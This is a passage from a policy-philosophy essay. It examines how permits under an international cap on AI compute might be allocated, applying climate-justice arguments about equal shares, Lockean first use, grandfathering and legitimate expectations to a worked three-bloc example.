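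Caney thinks that negotiating issues separately could make agreement harder, though some negotiators might still prefer to settle compute on its own because an agreement on global justice would take too long. Developing countries, including China, have refused to discuss emissions apart from their need to develop. Caney also cites Richard Benedick's account of the ozone negotiations, which succeeded only because governments linked limits on the harmful chemicals to technology transfer, financial help and the threat of trade restrictions. Plan A similarly links issues by offering other countries benefits for following the rules.

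### Necessities before luxuries

The American philosopher Henry Shue thinks basic needs should come before equal shares. He distinguishes subsistence emissions from luxury emissions, and Hickey quotes his view that it is unfair "to ask some people to surrender necessities so that other people can retain luxuries". Equal shares can produce this unfairness because, as Caney points out, some people need more fuel to keep warm, more electricity for medical equipment, or more transport because of a disability.

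One answer is to meet basic needs first and divide the rest equally. Caney reports that this is roughly the view of the philosopher Steve Vanderheiden. With 80 permits, the treaty parties might reserve 20 for health services, disaster warnings and similar uses, wherever people need them most. They would then divide the other 60 by population, giving 2.4 to Bloc A, 10.2 to Bloc B and 47.4 to Bloc C.

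A subsistence amount of compute is hard to define. People cannot live without energy for cooking, but nearly everyone lived without modern AI until a few years ago. The need may become more serious if hospitals and farms lose the skills to work without AI. For now, Shue's ranking of uses is probably more helpful than a minimum for each person. If the parties sell all the permits, a company that uses AI to choose advertisements can outbid a weather service that uses it to forecast floods. Reserving some permits for uses such as flood forecasting would prevent that, even if nobody could say how much compute a decent life requires. Under a cap that covers only high-stakes training, such as Christoph's, the problem would hardly arise, because both organizations could run their finished models without permits.

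### Helping poor people

In *Justice and Climate Change*, Posner and Sunstein accept that equal per capita permits would do much more for poor people than permits based on existing emissions. But they argue that if the aim is to help the poor, governments should help them directly, for example by paying to help poor countries or poor people adapt to a warmer climate. They also warn that insisting on many permits for poor countries could prevent any agreement, which might be a disaster for the countries most vulnerable to climate change.

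Equal shares are a blunt way to reduce poverty. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, according to figures that Dennis and colleagues cite, or roughly one in twelve. If a world body auctioned the compute permits and sent everyone the same amount, only about a twelfth of the money would reach people in extreme poverty, even with no fraud or waste. A fund that spent all the money on them could give each about twelve times as much.

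A defender of equal shares can answer that the claim doesn't rest on need. If compute belongs to everyone, a middle-income Brazilian has a right to her share for the same reason that a poor Malawian does. Both would also hold their shares by right, whereas aid depends on the donor's continued goodwill. This is a good reply for anyone who accepts that compute belongs to everyone. Those who support equal shares only because most people in Bloc C are poorer than most people in Bloc A can't give it, and should prefer the fund.

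The worry that countries won't agree to equal shares is serious for AI too. A permit in the worked example is worth 2 a year, the scarcity rent on one running unit. To keep running the 60 units it could run under grandfathering, Bloc A would have to buy 56.8 permits for about 114 a year. It may refuse to sign, and a cap without Bloc A, which holds most of the chips, would not limit much. But any transfer of that size would cause the same problem. If Bloc A will not pay 114 for permits, it probably won't pay 114 in aid either. Posner and Sunstein's alternative is easier to agree on mainly if it transfers less, or if donors like choosing where their money goes. The treaty could also reduce the shock by moving gradually from existing holdings to equal shares.

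### What a share is worth without a datacentre

An equal share of permits would not give a country the machines to use them. Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025) records speakers at the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum in June 2025 saying that roughly 30 countries hold most of the world's AI computing power. The moderator, Fabro Steibel, put Brazil's share at 0.2 per cent. Brazil has about 2.6 per cent of the world's population, so a population rule would give it about 2.1 of the 80 permits. If Steibel's figure also holds for AI chips, Brazil would have enough machines to use only 0.2 of a permit. Many poorer countries would be further behind, and some lack the reliable electricity to run a large datacentre.

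If countries could not sell their permits, equal shares would leave most of the cap unused. Bloc C would run its 10 units, Bloc A 3.2 and Bloc B 13.6, a total of 26.8 out of the permitted 80. A regulator who cared only about safety might welcome that, but Bloc C would gain little beyond the option to build later. If it could sell permits, it would use 10 itself and earn about 106 a year from the other 53.2.

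Caney points out that negotiators who hand out tradable emission permits are in effect handing out cash, so they have no reason to divide permits by a different principle from the one they would use for money. If compute permits can also be sold, giving Bloc C its 63.2 permits in the example is much the same as giving it 126 a year. An equal share of compute would then differ from an equal dividend only for a country that wants to use some of the permits itself, perhaps because it doesn't trust anyone else to run its public services.

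Another possibility is for the treaty to require datacentre owners to reserve computing time for people in countries with few chips. The speakers at the forum disagreed about how far remote access can replace local machines. Ivy Lau-Schindewolf of OpenAI, which has an interest in selling access, described reaching people with poor connections through WhatsApp. Elena Estavillo Flores, a former Mexican telecommunications regulator, thought that local infrastructure would let people in poorer regions make better use of their ingenuity. Alisson O'Beirne of the Canadian government said that access is not enough if the tools don't suit the communities using them. Nearly 3 billion people were still offline, according to Jason Slater of the UN's industrial development agency, and a right to computing time would be of little direct use to them.

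Steibel proposed pooling demand, as the vaccine alliance Gavi does. Countries and foundations pay into Gavi, which buys vaccines in bulk and distributes them, and he said it now accounts for more than a third of the vaccines bought worldwide each year. Large orders can persuade vaccine makers to produce more, but nobody can produce more compute than the treaty allows, so a buyers' club would only bid against everyone else. It would do better if its members already had equal shares, because it could exchange their permits for computing time on good terms.

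| Form of the share | What a country without datacentres receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Permits it cannot sell | The option to build later | Most permits go unused |
| Permits it can sell | Income, or compute if it builds | The government controls the sale |
| Reserved computing time abroad | Use of AI by people who are online | The host country can cut it off |
| Cash for each person | Money to spend on anything | No control over any compute |

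Dennis and colleagues sort the options for sharing AI's benefits in a similar way. Governments and companies could share the resources for developing AI, such as compute, data and expertise; access to finished systems; or money, through cash transfers, shares in AI companies or a global development fund. Dennis and colleagues don't call for equal shares, and their categories show that supporters of sharing want different things. Someone who mainly wants growth in poor countries may be content with money or access, but a government that wants to shape the technology itself will probably want resources. A powerful state may offer any of the three to win allies, and could later pressure those who accepted by threatening to withdraw it.

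The study also notes that sharing may be unnecessary where markets already spread AI quickly, since ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were available in most countries when the study was published. Sharing could also be dangerous if it gave more people access to harmful capabilities, which is a serious objection because the cap is meant to improve safety. Distributing cash instead would avoid that danger, though recipients might spend it on AI. For the near term, the study recommends low-risk measures such as paying for digital infrastructure and AI applications that serve development goals.

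### When governments keep the money

If the claim belongs to individuals, a government that sells its country's permits is selling something that belongs to its citizens. It could spend the money on the army or the president's relatives. Caney discusses this problem by drawing on the economist James Tobin, who defended food rations that families cannot sell, so that parents could not trade away their children's vitamins. Shue applied the same reasoning to the climate and proposed barring governments from selling some emission rights.

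A compute treaty could do likewise by setting aside part of each country's permits for schools, clinics and universities. A country without datacentres couldn't use these permits at home, so the treaty might let it exchange them for computing time abroad but not for cash. Caney accepts that such restrictions might be good policy for emissions, but denies that they show emissions need their own principle of justice. They don't seem to show that compute needs one either, although a treaty would still have to include them.

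The most direct protection is to pay people themselves. An international fund could bypass the government and send an equal sum to each person's bank account or phone. This would be hardest where it mattered most, in countries with incomplete population registers, few bank accounts and rulers who could tax the payments away. The treaty also depends on those rulers to admit inspectors looking for hidden datacentres, and a government that receives nothing has less reason to do so. The parties might therefore have to let it keep some of its citizens' money.

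## First use, labour and Locke's proviso

The owners of Bloc A's chips can argue against equal shares by saying that they bought and ran their machines before any rule limited computing, so the permits should go to them. Climate philosophers rarely accept this reasoning, known as grandfathering, for emissions. Bovens quotes Caney as saying he knew of no moral or political philosopher who defended it, and then defends it himself, with many qualifications. He adapts the argument about farmland that the English philosopher John Locke used in *Second Treatise* (1689) to explain how private property could begin.

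### Labour and its limits

Locke assumed that God gave the earth to all people in common, so he had to explain how anyone could come to own part of it. If a hungry man had needed everyone's consent before eating an acorn, he would have starved. Locke argued that each person owns himself and therefore his labour, so whoever gathers acorns has joined something of his own to them, and nobody else may take them. A farmer acquires land in the same way, by clearing, ploughing and planting it.

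Locke set two conditions on acquiring property through labour. The taker must leave "enough, and as good" for others, as someone who drinks from a river leaves plenty of water for the next person. Philosophers call this the Lockean proviso. The taker must also avoid wasting what he takes. If a farmer fences a meadow and lets the grass rot, someone else may use it.

Locke thought people without land also gained from enclosure. He estimated that a farmed acre yields at least ten times as much as a wild one, so a family that lives on ten acres instead of a hundred in effect gives ninety back. He also held that money let people own far more than they could use themselves, because gold does not spoil and everyone had tacitly agreed to value it.

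### The water hole

Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, revived this argument while doubting parts of it. He asked whether an astronaut who clears a patch of Mars owns the whole planet or only the patch. He kept the proviso in a weaker form, under which taking an unowned thing is legitimate unless it leaves people who can no longer use it worse off. Having less left to claim does not count as being worse off, and neither does facing a new competitor. Someone whose taking would breach the proviso may still go ahead if he compensates the people he harms.

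The proviso also restricts owners after they acquire something. Nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes. If all the other water holes dry up, the owner of the last one may not charge whatever he likes either, even though he did nothing wrong. Nozick makes an exception for an owner whose hole survived because he took special precautions.

Nozick contrasts this owner with a medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals and sells it only on her own terms. Patients may die without the drug, but she has not taken anything they would otherwise have had, since they can buy the same chemicals. For Nozick, the proviso concerns what an owner takes away from other people, not how badly they need what the owner has.

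### From farmland to the atmosphere

Bovens begins with unused land. People fence off plots of different sizes, depending on their needs and ambitions, while others prefer to work for wages. Each new farm makes some people better off and nobody worse off, and nobody takes more than they can use. People stop fencing off land once further farms would harm others. Bovens sees nothing unfair in the unequal holdings that result.

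He then tells the same story about the atmosphere. Before industry, people used it for little except breathing. Factory owners began to use its capacity to absorb greenhouse gases, some heavily and some lightly. For a time many people gained and nobody lost. When the capacity started to run out, any further use would have caused harm, so the commons had to close. Each emitter could then keep emitting at its existing level, and anyone who wanted to emit more would have to buy the right to. On this view, a factory that emitted within the limit has earned a claim to go on emitting, just as a farmer who ploughed a field has earned the field.

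Bovens admits that this version is close to laughable, but he asks why people who accept the argument for land reject it for the air. He tests three differences between land and air.

The most familiar difference between land and the atmosphere is that only land can be fenced. Bovens thinks this changes only the form of the claim. A field's boundaries roughly fix how much its owner can grow, so owning the plot is enough. Fish move about, so a limit on each boat's catch works better than a private patch of lake. Pittsburgh lies under a tiny part of the atmosphere but uses a great deal of its capacity to absorb emissions, so its claim has to be a quota.

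Someone who takes too much water upstream leaves less for people downstream who also want to use it, whereas excess emissions flood the homes of people in Tuvalu, who may not want to emit at all. Bovens replies with the example of farms that spoil countryside where city people go for recreation. The authorities might forbid new farms, but he doubts that they would break up existing ones and share out the land equally. Like excess emissions, an AI disaster would harm people who never wanted to take part in the activity that caused it, in this case training models.

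The remaining difference is that countries discovered the limit late and then ignored it. Bovens separates the time when emissions became wrong from the time when emitters became blameworthy. Emissions became wrong once they threatened harm, even if nobody knew it yet. He admits that he cannot date that moment, but thinks that today's inequalities had roughly taken shape by then. He compares the emitters to fruit growers who discover that their orchards have been draining a shared water source. The growers must cut back, and the richest may have to cut most, but he does not think that everyone living nearby should now get an equal share of the water. He notes that the European Union sets national fishing quotas partly by how much each economy depends on fishing, not by population. So he gives some weight to investments made before the limit, and expects countries that exceeded it to make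 amends.

### A defence that ends close to equality

The political economist Eric Neumayer had already objected that grandfathering fails Nozick's own test, because global warming clearly leaves other people worse off. Bovens's answer for the early years is that the first steam engine harmed nobody in Tuvalu. But he does not think this settles what emitters may do now. He says that if India and the United States emitted in a ratio of 1 to 100 per person when the limit arrived, fixing that ratio forever would border on "moral madness".

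Bovens explains why with the example of a boating lake that has become crowded by 1960, where the authorities license the existing boats and no others. This seems fair enough, because a newcomer who cannot get a licence can try another lake or another hobby. But a country that cannot get emission permits may stay poor, and it has nowhere else to go. Like the owner of the last water hole, the early emitters then hold something that others badly need. Bovens thinks changed circumstances should undo ownership only when they seriously breach the proviso. Someone who turned an ugly field into an orchard, for example, should not lose it merely because the neighbours would now prefer a park. Careful management also counts in the owner's favour. Bovens adds that this credit fades with each generation, and he questions what credit a water-hole owner's heir deserves for spending his time surfing.

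Bovens ends by asking negotiators to balance five concerns: respect for investments made before the limit, payment for emissions beyond it, equality and relief from poverty, enough room for poorer countries to develop, and less waste. He says rich countries waste capacity on frivolous consumption and poorer ones on dirty industries. Permits would start out unequal and gradually converge. This is a much weaker claim than chip owners would need to keep their shares permanently.

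### The cake and the inventors

Even this moderate position has critics. *The Intrinsic Justifiability of Grandfathering in Climate Politics* (Kamminga, 2020) reports an objection by the philosopher Rudolf Schuessler, who points out that the capacity to absorb emissions hardly renews itself, so using it is like eating a cake. Someone who has already eaten a fair share while others were starting has no right to a larger piece, or to keep eating at the same speed. Another critic, Carl Knight, notes that people born later never had a chance to be first.

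Schuessler (2017) still supports temporary grandfathering, but for a different reason. *A Luck-Based Moral Defense of Grandfathering* argues that people in industrial countries discovered around 1990, through no fault of their own, that they had to change their way of life. People who suffer such a shock should have time to adapt, so industrial countries may cut their emissions in steps. This argument is based on the disruption people face, not on their having used the atmosphere first.

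The cake objection is weaker for compute. An annual cap allows the same total each year regardless of past use, so early users do not use up latecomers' share. The lake is a better comparison. The exception is a large model that a company trained before the treaty and may keep. If the number of such models in the world adds to the danger, their owners have left less room for latecomers.

Kamminga tries to avoid the question of how to divide a common resource with what he calls resources grandfathering. He argues that coal and oil were not useful resources until Western inventors learned to exploit them. Following the economist Olivier Godard, he says the same about the atmosphere's absorptive capacity, which nobody had a reason to want before industry. On this view, early industrialisers created these resources rather than being the first to take something that already belonged to everyone,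 and this entitles them to higher emissions for longer. He denies the same privilege to China, India and Qatar, however much they emit, and adds that rich countries must still avoid harming others and pay according to their means.

Compute seems to suit this argument better than the atmosphere does, because people invented chips. But the claim would then belong to the inventors, and a cloud company that only bought chips would have a much weaker one. Locke observed that the labour behind a loaf of bread includes that of the people who made the plough, cut the timber and fitted out the ship. An AI chip also depends on the labour of many people, since an American firm may design it and a Taiwanese firm may make it with Dutch machines. This labour does not give the claim to any single bloc, and most of the people who supplied it have already been paid. Whether the builders deserve more is a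 separate question from whether first use gives them a right.

Nozick's view of patents also counts against Kamminga. Nozick thought an inventor may not stop others who independently invent the same thing from using it, and that patents should expire roughly when someone else would have made the same discovery. So inventing a resource first may earn a head start, but not permanent control of it.

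### Buying chips before a cap

Without a cap, the world has no fixed stock of chips, so one company's purchase does not permanently reduce what others can have. Silicon is abundant, and factories can make more chips if people order them. Early buyers therefore look more like Nozick's researcher than like the owner of a water hole. Their orders may even have helped latecomers by paying for better designs and larger fabs, much as Locke thought farming increased the food available to everyone.

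Factory capacity is limited in any given year, however, so a customer that reserves much of TSMC's output makes others wait or pay more. On a strict reading of Locke's words, buyers in a shortage do not leave "enough and as good" for others. On Nozick's version they do nothing wrong, since competition for supplies does not count as making others worse off, and a disappointed buyer is no worse off than if nobody had made AI chips. The difference between the two readings may not matter for long to customers who are free to buy, because the world's stock is growing two- or threefold a year and they can usually buy better chips a little later.

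American export controls bar Chinese firms from buying many of the best chips. The American government imposed these controls, not the companies that bought the chips instead. But if the controls were unjust, Bloc A's 75 units partly reflect an injustice, and Bloc B could object to a rule that turns those holdings into permanent shares. That objection fails if the controls were a legitimate security measure. Anyone who wants to base permits on past holdings therefore has to judge first whether the history behind them was just.

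The position of buyers also changes once governments start to negotiate a cap. Suppose that Bloc A expects permits to follow holdings and quickly buys another 25 units. The world now has 125 units, and grandfathering gives Bloc A 64 of the 80 permits instead of 60. Bloc B drops from 12 to 9.6 and Bloc C from 8 to 6.4. Bloc A's four extra permits all come from the other two blocs, although it bought the units before the cap existed. Such purchases breach even Nozick's proviso, because they take permits that others would have received.

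Damon, Cole, Ostrom and colleagues (2019), in *Grandfathering: Environmental Uses and Impacts*, found that grandfathering removes the incentive for users to cut back before a rule takes effect. In the example, it also rewards them for expanding. Counting only the chips each bloc held before the talks began would discourage this, but would also exclude many chips bought for ordinary reasons. The study also found that grandfathering may be the only way to get existing users to negotiate, which is a reason to offer it even if first use gives them no claim.

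### When computing became dangerous

A safety cap implies that computing above a certain total puts others at unacceptable risk. If that total is the 80 units in the example, the first 80 left everyone else safe enough and the last 20 did not. Bovens would then start from what each bloc held when the world reached 80 units.

This date would be very recent. If computing power grew 3.3-fold a year, the world would have reached 80 units only about ten weeks before it reached 100. Suppose Bloc A bought 18 of the last 20 units, and Blocs B and C bought one each. The three blocs then held 57, 14 and 9 units at the limit, so Bloc A would start with 57 permits instead of 60. Poorer countries have a large complaint about excess emissions because these accumulated for decades. The equivalent complaint about chips would be small if the cap is right.

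But the cap might be only a cautious guess, and compute is a poor measure of danger, so it makes more sense to ask whether each developer's conduct breached the proviso than whether each chip did. Nozick's comparison is also hard to apply, because a developer may have given people useful medicines while exposing them to a small chance of catastrophe, and those people never agreed to the exchange.

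The same estimate of danger has to justify both the cap and the early users' claims. Early users have a good record if unlimited computing is nearly harmless, but then the world has little reason for a cap. If it is very dangerous, the cap makes sense, but developers who kept expanding have exposed everyone to that danger. A chip owner who calls the risk trivial when discussing the past and grave when discussing limits on competitors is inconsistent.

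Hickey argues that even before any institution enforces a limit, people must keep their use of the Earth's absorptive capacity within a justifiable range, or share the benefits fairly if they exceed it. If the world's tolerance for AI risk were a similar shared capacity, a company that used too much of it before the treaty would owe others something. But a small developer with good safeguards would not owe anything merely for starting early.

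First use is nearly irrelevant when the cap is far above present stocks. Present owners have used less than half a per cent of the compute that Plan A would allow the United States alone in 2032. Locke's argument may protect what they have already built, but they have not mixed their labour with machines that nobody has made. Dividing the whole future total in proportion to present holdings would be like giving the astronaut in Nozick's example a whole planet because he cleared one patch of it.

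### When a valid title lapses

An owner who did nothing wrong may still lose some rights when circumstances change. In *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2004) imagines several groups on a plain, each with its own water hole. While there is plenty of water, each group may keep the others away. Then a drought dries up every hole in the east but one, and its owners must share it with everyone there. Waldron thinks they may even have to ration their own use.

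Waldron also uses this story to argue, more controversially, that changed circumstances can supersede an injustice. If one group had forced its way into another's water hole before the drought, the intrusion would have been wrong at the time, but he holds that the intruders would be entitled to share the water once the drought came. He first applied this idea to New Zealand, where the British Crown acquired Maori land on unjust terms, his own ancestors were among the settlers, and the population has since grown about twentyfold. He stresses that the passage of time alone does not supersede an injustice, and that something that matters to justice has to change.

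Truccone-Borgogno (2022), in *The supersession thesis, climate change, and the rights of future people*, separates this case from one in which a right lapses without any earlier wrong. On his account, a right lapses this way when the owner loses it involuntarily and not because of misconduct, new rights replace it, and a change in circumstances explains both. He applies this reasoning to a carbon budget, even though people set the budget by deciding how much warming future generations can bear. So chip owners cannot reject the comparison with a dried-up water hole simply because a treaty sets the compute cap.

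The condition about new rights is harder to meet. Everyone may have a right that others do not expose them to catastrophe, and this could end an owner's right to run as many chips as she likes. In the example, it would justify switching off 20 units. But it gives Bloc C no right to use the 80 units that stay on. Bloc C needs a further argument for that, such as the importance of AI to its hospitals or economic development. Waldron's groups have to share because their neighbours will otherwise go without water. Few people now need AI in that way, although the case for sharing would grow stronger if more people came to depend on it.

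Smuggled chips, which may make up a large part of China's compute, may be a case of superseded injustice. If Chinese hospitals came to depend on those chips, Waldron's reasoning might allow the hospitals to keep using them even if the smuggling was wrong. That would not justify giving the Chinese government extra permits for the chips, since extra permits go well beyond what the hospitals need. *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution* adds that a change in circumstances may end a claim to get something back without ending a claim to reparation. On that view, the United States could still ask for a payment, if the smuggling wronged it at all.

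### Owning a chip and being allowed to run it

Someone can own a chip without being free to run it, just as someone can own a transmitter without being free to broadcast. A cap leaves the chip's owner free to keep it, sell it or switch it off, and it does not let anyone else use the chip without her consent. What she loses is the freedom to run it without a permit. Bloc A's position in the example shows the difference:

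| Bloc A's position | No cap | Cap, permits by holdings | Cap, permits by population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips it owns | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Chips its own permits let it run | No permit needed | 60 | 3.2 |
| May others use its chips without consent? | No | No | No |
| May others add and run chips without permits? | Yes | No | No |

Locke's argument best supports ownership of the chips, which the cap does not change. To justify a right to the permits, chip owners also need Bovens's claim that people who use a limited capacity earn a right to keep using it. Locke would probably disagree once a treaty exists. He held that where a country's law keeps land in common, nobody may enclose any of it without the consent of the other commoners, because what remains would not be as good as the whole. If a treaty puts the world's total computing under joint rules, that computing is more like this kind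 of common than like empty land.

Bovens's claim may also reward the wrong companies. In his lake example, the fisherman both owns the boat and catches the fish, but Amazon and Google own chips on which Anthropic trains its models. The permits should go to the cloud companies if investment earns the claim, and to Anthropic if use does. Locke counted turf that his servant cut as his own, so he would let a company claim what its employees make, but this does not settle a dispute between an AI company and the cloud company whose chips it uses. Locke's rule against waste would reduce both claims. A company that left its chips in a warehouse for lack of electricity has used none of the limited capacity and, on this argument, has earned no permits.

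Owners of idle chips have a better argument from elsewhere in Nozick. He thought that people who forbid a risky activity for their own safety must compensate those they stop for the disadvantages this causes. This would entitle Bloc A to a payment for the 15 units it must switch off under grandfathering. Only part of a running unit's yearly cost of 1 is a return on capital, so at competitive prices the lost return on those 15 units is less than 15 a year. Sixty free permits would bring Bloc A a scarcity rent of 120 a year. Grandfathering would therefore give Bloc A far more than it would be owed for the ban, and the difference comes from the limit on competitors. *A Georgist Approach to Emissions Rights (2024)* objects to Bovens for this reason, arguing that labour gives a claim to the value it adds to a resource but not to the extra price that comes from scarcity.

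A claim from first use should probably also expire. Unlike land, AI chips become obsolete within a few years, and it is unclear why a machine that no longer exists should entitle its former owner to run a new one. Nozick's suggestion about patents gives a rough way to set an expiry date. If Bloc C's stock of 10 units had grown as fast as the world's, by 2.5 to 3.3 times a year, it would have reached Bloc A's 75 units in about two years. Bloc C might have managed this without export controls or a shortage of electricity, but many of its members have little prospect of growing so fast. A longer period for Bloc A would then rest on its competitors' poverty, which Bloc A's labour did not produce.

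## Legitimate expectations and keeping existing holdings

Even without the argument from first use, the owners of Bloc A's chips can object to suddenly losing the freedom to run them. They bought the chips when the law let them run as many as they liked, and they planned on that basis. Philosophers and lawyers call this kind of claim a legitimate expectation. It comes from reasonable reliance on existing rules, and it entitles people to some consideration when the rules change.

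A claim based on legitimate expectations doesn't depend on merit. A company that acquired a datacentre in a merger may have done nothing to deserve it, but may have borrowed money on the assumption that the datacentre could stay open. The claim also doesn't depend on labour or use, as Locke's and Bovens's arguments do, so a company whose chips were still in a warehouse could make it.

People who own no chips can have legitimate expectations too. In *Who should get what when governments change the rules?*, Green (2019) treats coal workers as well as coal corporations as typical losers from climate laws. A compute cap could similarly harm datacentre technicians, power companies that built lines to new sites, and hospitals that reorganised their work around AI. Giving permits to chip owners might not help any of them.

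### What makes an expectation legitimate

In *A Theory of Legitimate Expectations*, Brown argues that a legitimate expectation combines a prediction about what someone will do with a belief about what they should do, and that a person needs good grounds for both. A chip owner could correctly predict that no government will limit its computing and still have no grounds for thinking that governments should leave it alone.

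Philosophers disagree about what counts as good grounds for an expectation. Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, looked mainly to the law. He contrasted a hunter, who can rely only on strength and cunning to keep the deer he has killed, with someone who has bought a deer under a legal system that protects property. He wanted lawmakers to disappoint people's settled expectations as little as possible. This view favors chip owners, since no law limited how much they could compute. But firms in Kenya were also free under Kenyan law to buy chips and run them later, so a cap disappoints them too. The main difference is that the present owners have already spent the money.

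John Rawls, the American political philosopher, tied legitimate expectations to just institutions. People who do their part under just rules may claim what the rules promised them. In a 1975 passage that Brown quotes, Allen Buchanan concluded from this that if new information shows an arrangement has become unjust, the expectations people formed under it lose their legitimacy "instantaneously". A discovery on Monday that running more than 80 units is dangerous could then cancel the claim of someone who bought a chip on Sunday. Brown doubts that this is Rawls's own view, because Rawls was describing a just society and did not say what happens in an unjust one. The conclusion is also hard to accept because, although the discovery may justify switching off the buyer's chip, it does not show that she should bear the whole loss.

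Meyer and Sanklecha (2011) propose a less demanding test in *Individual Expectations and Climate Justice*. They consider people in industrialised countries who expect to go on emitting far more than a fair share. This expectation is reasonable as a prediction if it describes the present accurately and there is no good reason to expect radical change. It is also politically legitimate while a legitimate state's laws allow the emissions, even if the level is unjust. But once such a state passes a legitimate law against them, it may enforce that law. They argue that the old expectation gives nobody a veto, but is a reason to introduce the new rules with as little disruption as an effective solution permits.

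Brown thinks that the source of the expectation matters most. If a government agency has authority over a matter and leads someone to believe that it will act in a certain way, it has a duty to do so unless there are stronger reasons not to. A government that licensed a datacentre and lent money for its chips would therefore have a stronger duty to the owner than one that had said nothing about compute.

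A government owes this duty only to the owners it encouraged. Kenya's government never led Amazon to believe that it could run unlimited chips in Virginia. On Brown's account, Amazon might have a claim against the American government but not against Bloc C. The American government could not use that claim to demand a larger share of the world's permits, and would have to meet it from its own share or its own budget.

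### Whether owners could see a cap coming

Chip owners had some warning. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and Miotti published his draft treaty in 2023. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a Center for AI Safety statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

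Some of these events were better evidence than others that a cap was coming. Export controls restrict who may buy chips, not how many an owner may run, and they protected the American lead, so an American cloud company could reasonably have taken them as a sign that its government wanted it to build more. The draft treaties did propose limits on owners, but no government had adopted one, and even Kokotajlo's group thought its own Plan A was unlikely. By Meyer and Sanklecha's test, an owner in 2026 could still reasonably predict that it would go on computing freely.

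Owners have a weaker claim to keep their holdings if the test is whether they knew they might be doing something wrong. Meyer and Sanklecha report that the philosopher Axel Gosseries has looked for the date after which people could no longer plead ignorance about emissions. They accept 1995, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its second report, as the latest plausible date. AI has had no comparable moment, because researchers still disagree widely about how dangerous large training runs are. A hospital that bought chips to read scans can plead ignorance, but the companies whose heads signed the 2023 statement can hardly claim that nobody warned them.

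The cut-off date largely determines how much existing compute a rule would protect. At recent growth rates, roughly 94 to 97 per cent of the capacity in use at the end of 2026 was added after 2023. A rule that protected only chips bought before the first public calls for a cap would therefore protect almost none of the existing stock. A later date, such as the day governments announce negotiations, would protect most of it, give a much clearer warning, and limit the reward for stockpiling chips.

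Even a small chance of a cap could reduce the compensation owners are due. Suppose an investor thinks there is a one in ten chance that a cap will soon make a chip worthless. She will buy it only if she expects about 11 per cent more from it if no cap comes, to make up for that risk. If the cap does come and a government compensates her in full, she is paid twice for the same risk. However, many buyers probably ignored the possibility, and it is hard to tell how much it affected the price of a chip or a share in a cloud company.

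### What reliance protects

A rule change can cost an owner the money it has already spent and the profit it hoped to make. The case for protecting money already spent is stronger, because the owner cannot undo the purchase. The profit was always uncertain, since a better chip, a cheaper rival or a fall in demand could have removed it without anyone owing the owner compensation.

This distinction makes a large difference in the worked example, where running a unit costs 1 a year. Suppose that 0.4 of this pays for electricity and staff, and 0.6 repays the price of the chips with a normal return. (The split is invented.) When a unit is idle, its owner saves the 0.4 but loses the 0.6. The 20 units that the treaty switches off therefore cost their owners 12 a year. Under grandfathering, Bloc A bears 9 of this, Bloc B 1.8 and Bloc C 1.2. If the idle chips would have lasted another four years,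 the total loss is 48, less than a third of the scarcity rent that the other 80 units earn in a single year.

No owner could have relied on that scarcity rent in the ordinary way, because it did not exist before the cap. A company might have bought chips hoping that a treaty would give it valuable permits, but that would have been a bet on a new rule. Reliance is therefore a much better argument for compensating owners for idle machines than for giving them a free permit for every machine that keeps running. Brown similarly argues that government agencies may frustrate legitimate expectations for the public good as long as they pay adequate compensation, which is easier when the loss is small and temporary.

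Gosseries argues that the people whom the old rules disadvantaged should not have to pay the compensation. In his example, some men who built their careers on unfair advantages lose out when sex discrimination at work ends, but it would be absurd for them to demand payment from women. Knight (2013), in *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering*, agrees but points out that some men will lose more than others, and that those who lose less could help those who lose more.

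Chip owners could share their losses in the same way. If the treaty gave permits to owners, a levy of 0.15 a year on each of the 80 running units would cover the 12 lost on the idle ones and leave the owners of running units most of their scarcity rent of 2 per unit. Bloc C's governments would have to pay only the levy on their own eight units. If a public body auctioned the permits, it could pay the compensation from the revenue.

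If the cap were far above the present stock of chips, owners would have little to be compensated for. Under Plan A, for instance, all existing chips could keep running, so the money spent on them would not be wasted. Owners might still object that they could no longer expand as fast as they had planned, but that objection concerns future profit.

### Moderate grandfathering

Meyer and Sanklecha's advice to limit disruption leaves open whether existing users should also receive larger shares. In *What is grandfathering?*, Carl Knight (2012) argues that they should, to some extent. He distinguishes three versions of grandfathering. The strong version allocates shares by past emissions alone, which would keep poor countries from developing. The weak version uses past emissions only to break ties. Knight defends the moderate version, in which past emissions always count in favour of a larger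 share, though other reasons may outweigh them.

Moderate grandfathering has a precedent in the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which set rich countries' limits as percentages of their 1990 emissions. Most had to cut emissions to 92 per cent of that level, while Australia could rise to 108 per cent and Iceland to 110. Poor countries had no limits. The limits therefore depended on wealth and national circumstances as well as past emissions.

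Knight's argument is based on the burden of adjusting. In his example, High and Low are equally rich, but High emits 10 tonnes a year and Low only 5. Together they must come down to 10 tonnes. Equal shares would cut High's emissions by half and leave Low's unchanged. Knight suggests something like 6 tonnes for High and 4 for Low, so that High still makes the deeper cut but Low shares the burden.

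High probably finds each tonne easier to give up than Low does, because Low has already made the easiest cuts. But High must give up many more tonnes to reach the same level, and its people have organised their working lives around those emissions. They may live in suburbs without buses, for example.

Knight then adds a third party, Poor, whose people gain more from each extra tonne. Poor should get the largest share, but High's dependence still makes a difference. Of 10 tonnes, it might be right for Poor to get 6 if it shared them with High, and 7 if it shared them with Low. Knight thinks utilitarians, who want the most welfare overall, would accept this reasoning, as would many egalitarians, who want people to be equally well off, and many of those who give priority to the worst off.

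Bovens thinks that people who emitted within the limit earned a right by doing so, but Knight finds it absurd that emitting carbon could in itself create an entitlement. On Knight's view, High gets more only because a sudden cut would hurt, so the extra share shrinks if adjusting turns out to be easy and disappears once High has adjusted. He thinks it matters little whether the emissions were justified in the first place, and quotes the philosopher Garrett Cullity's remark that it could be defensible to continue activities that it was indefensible to start.

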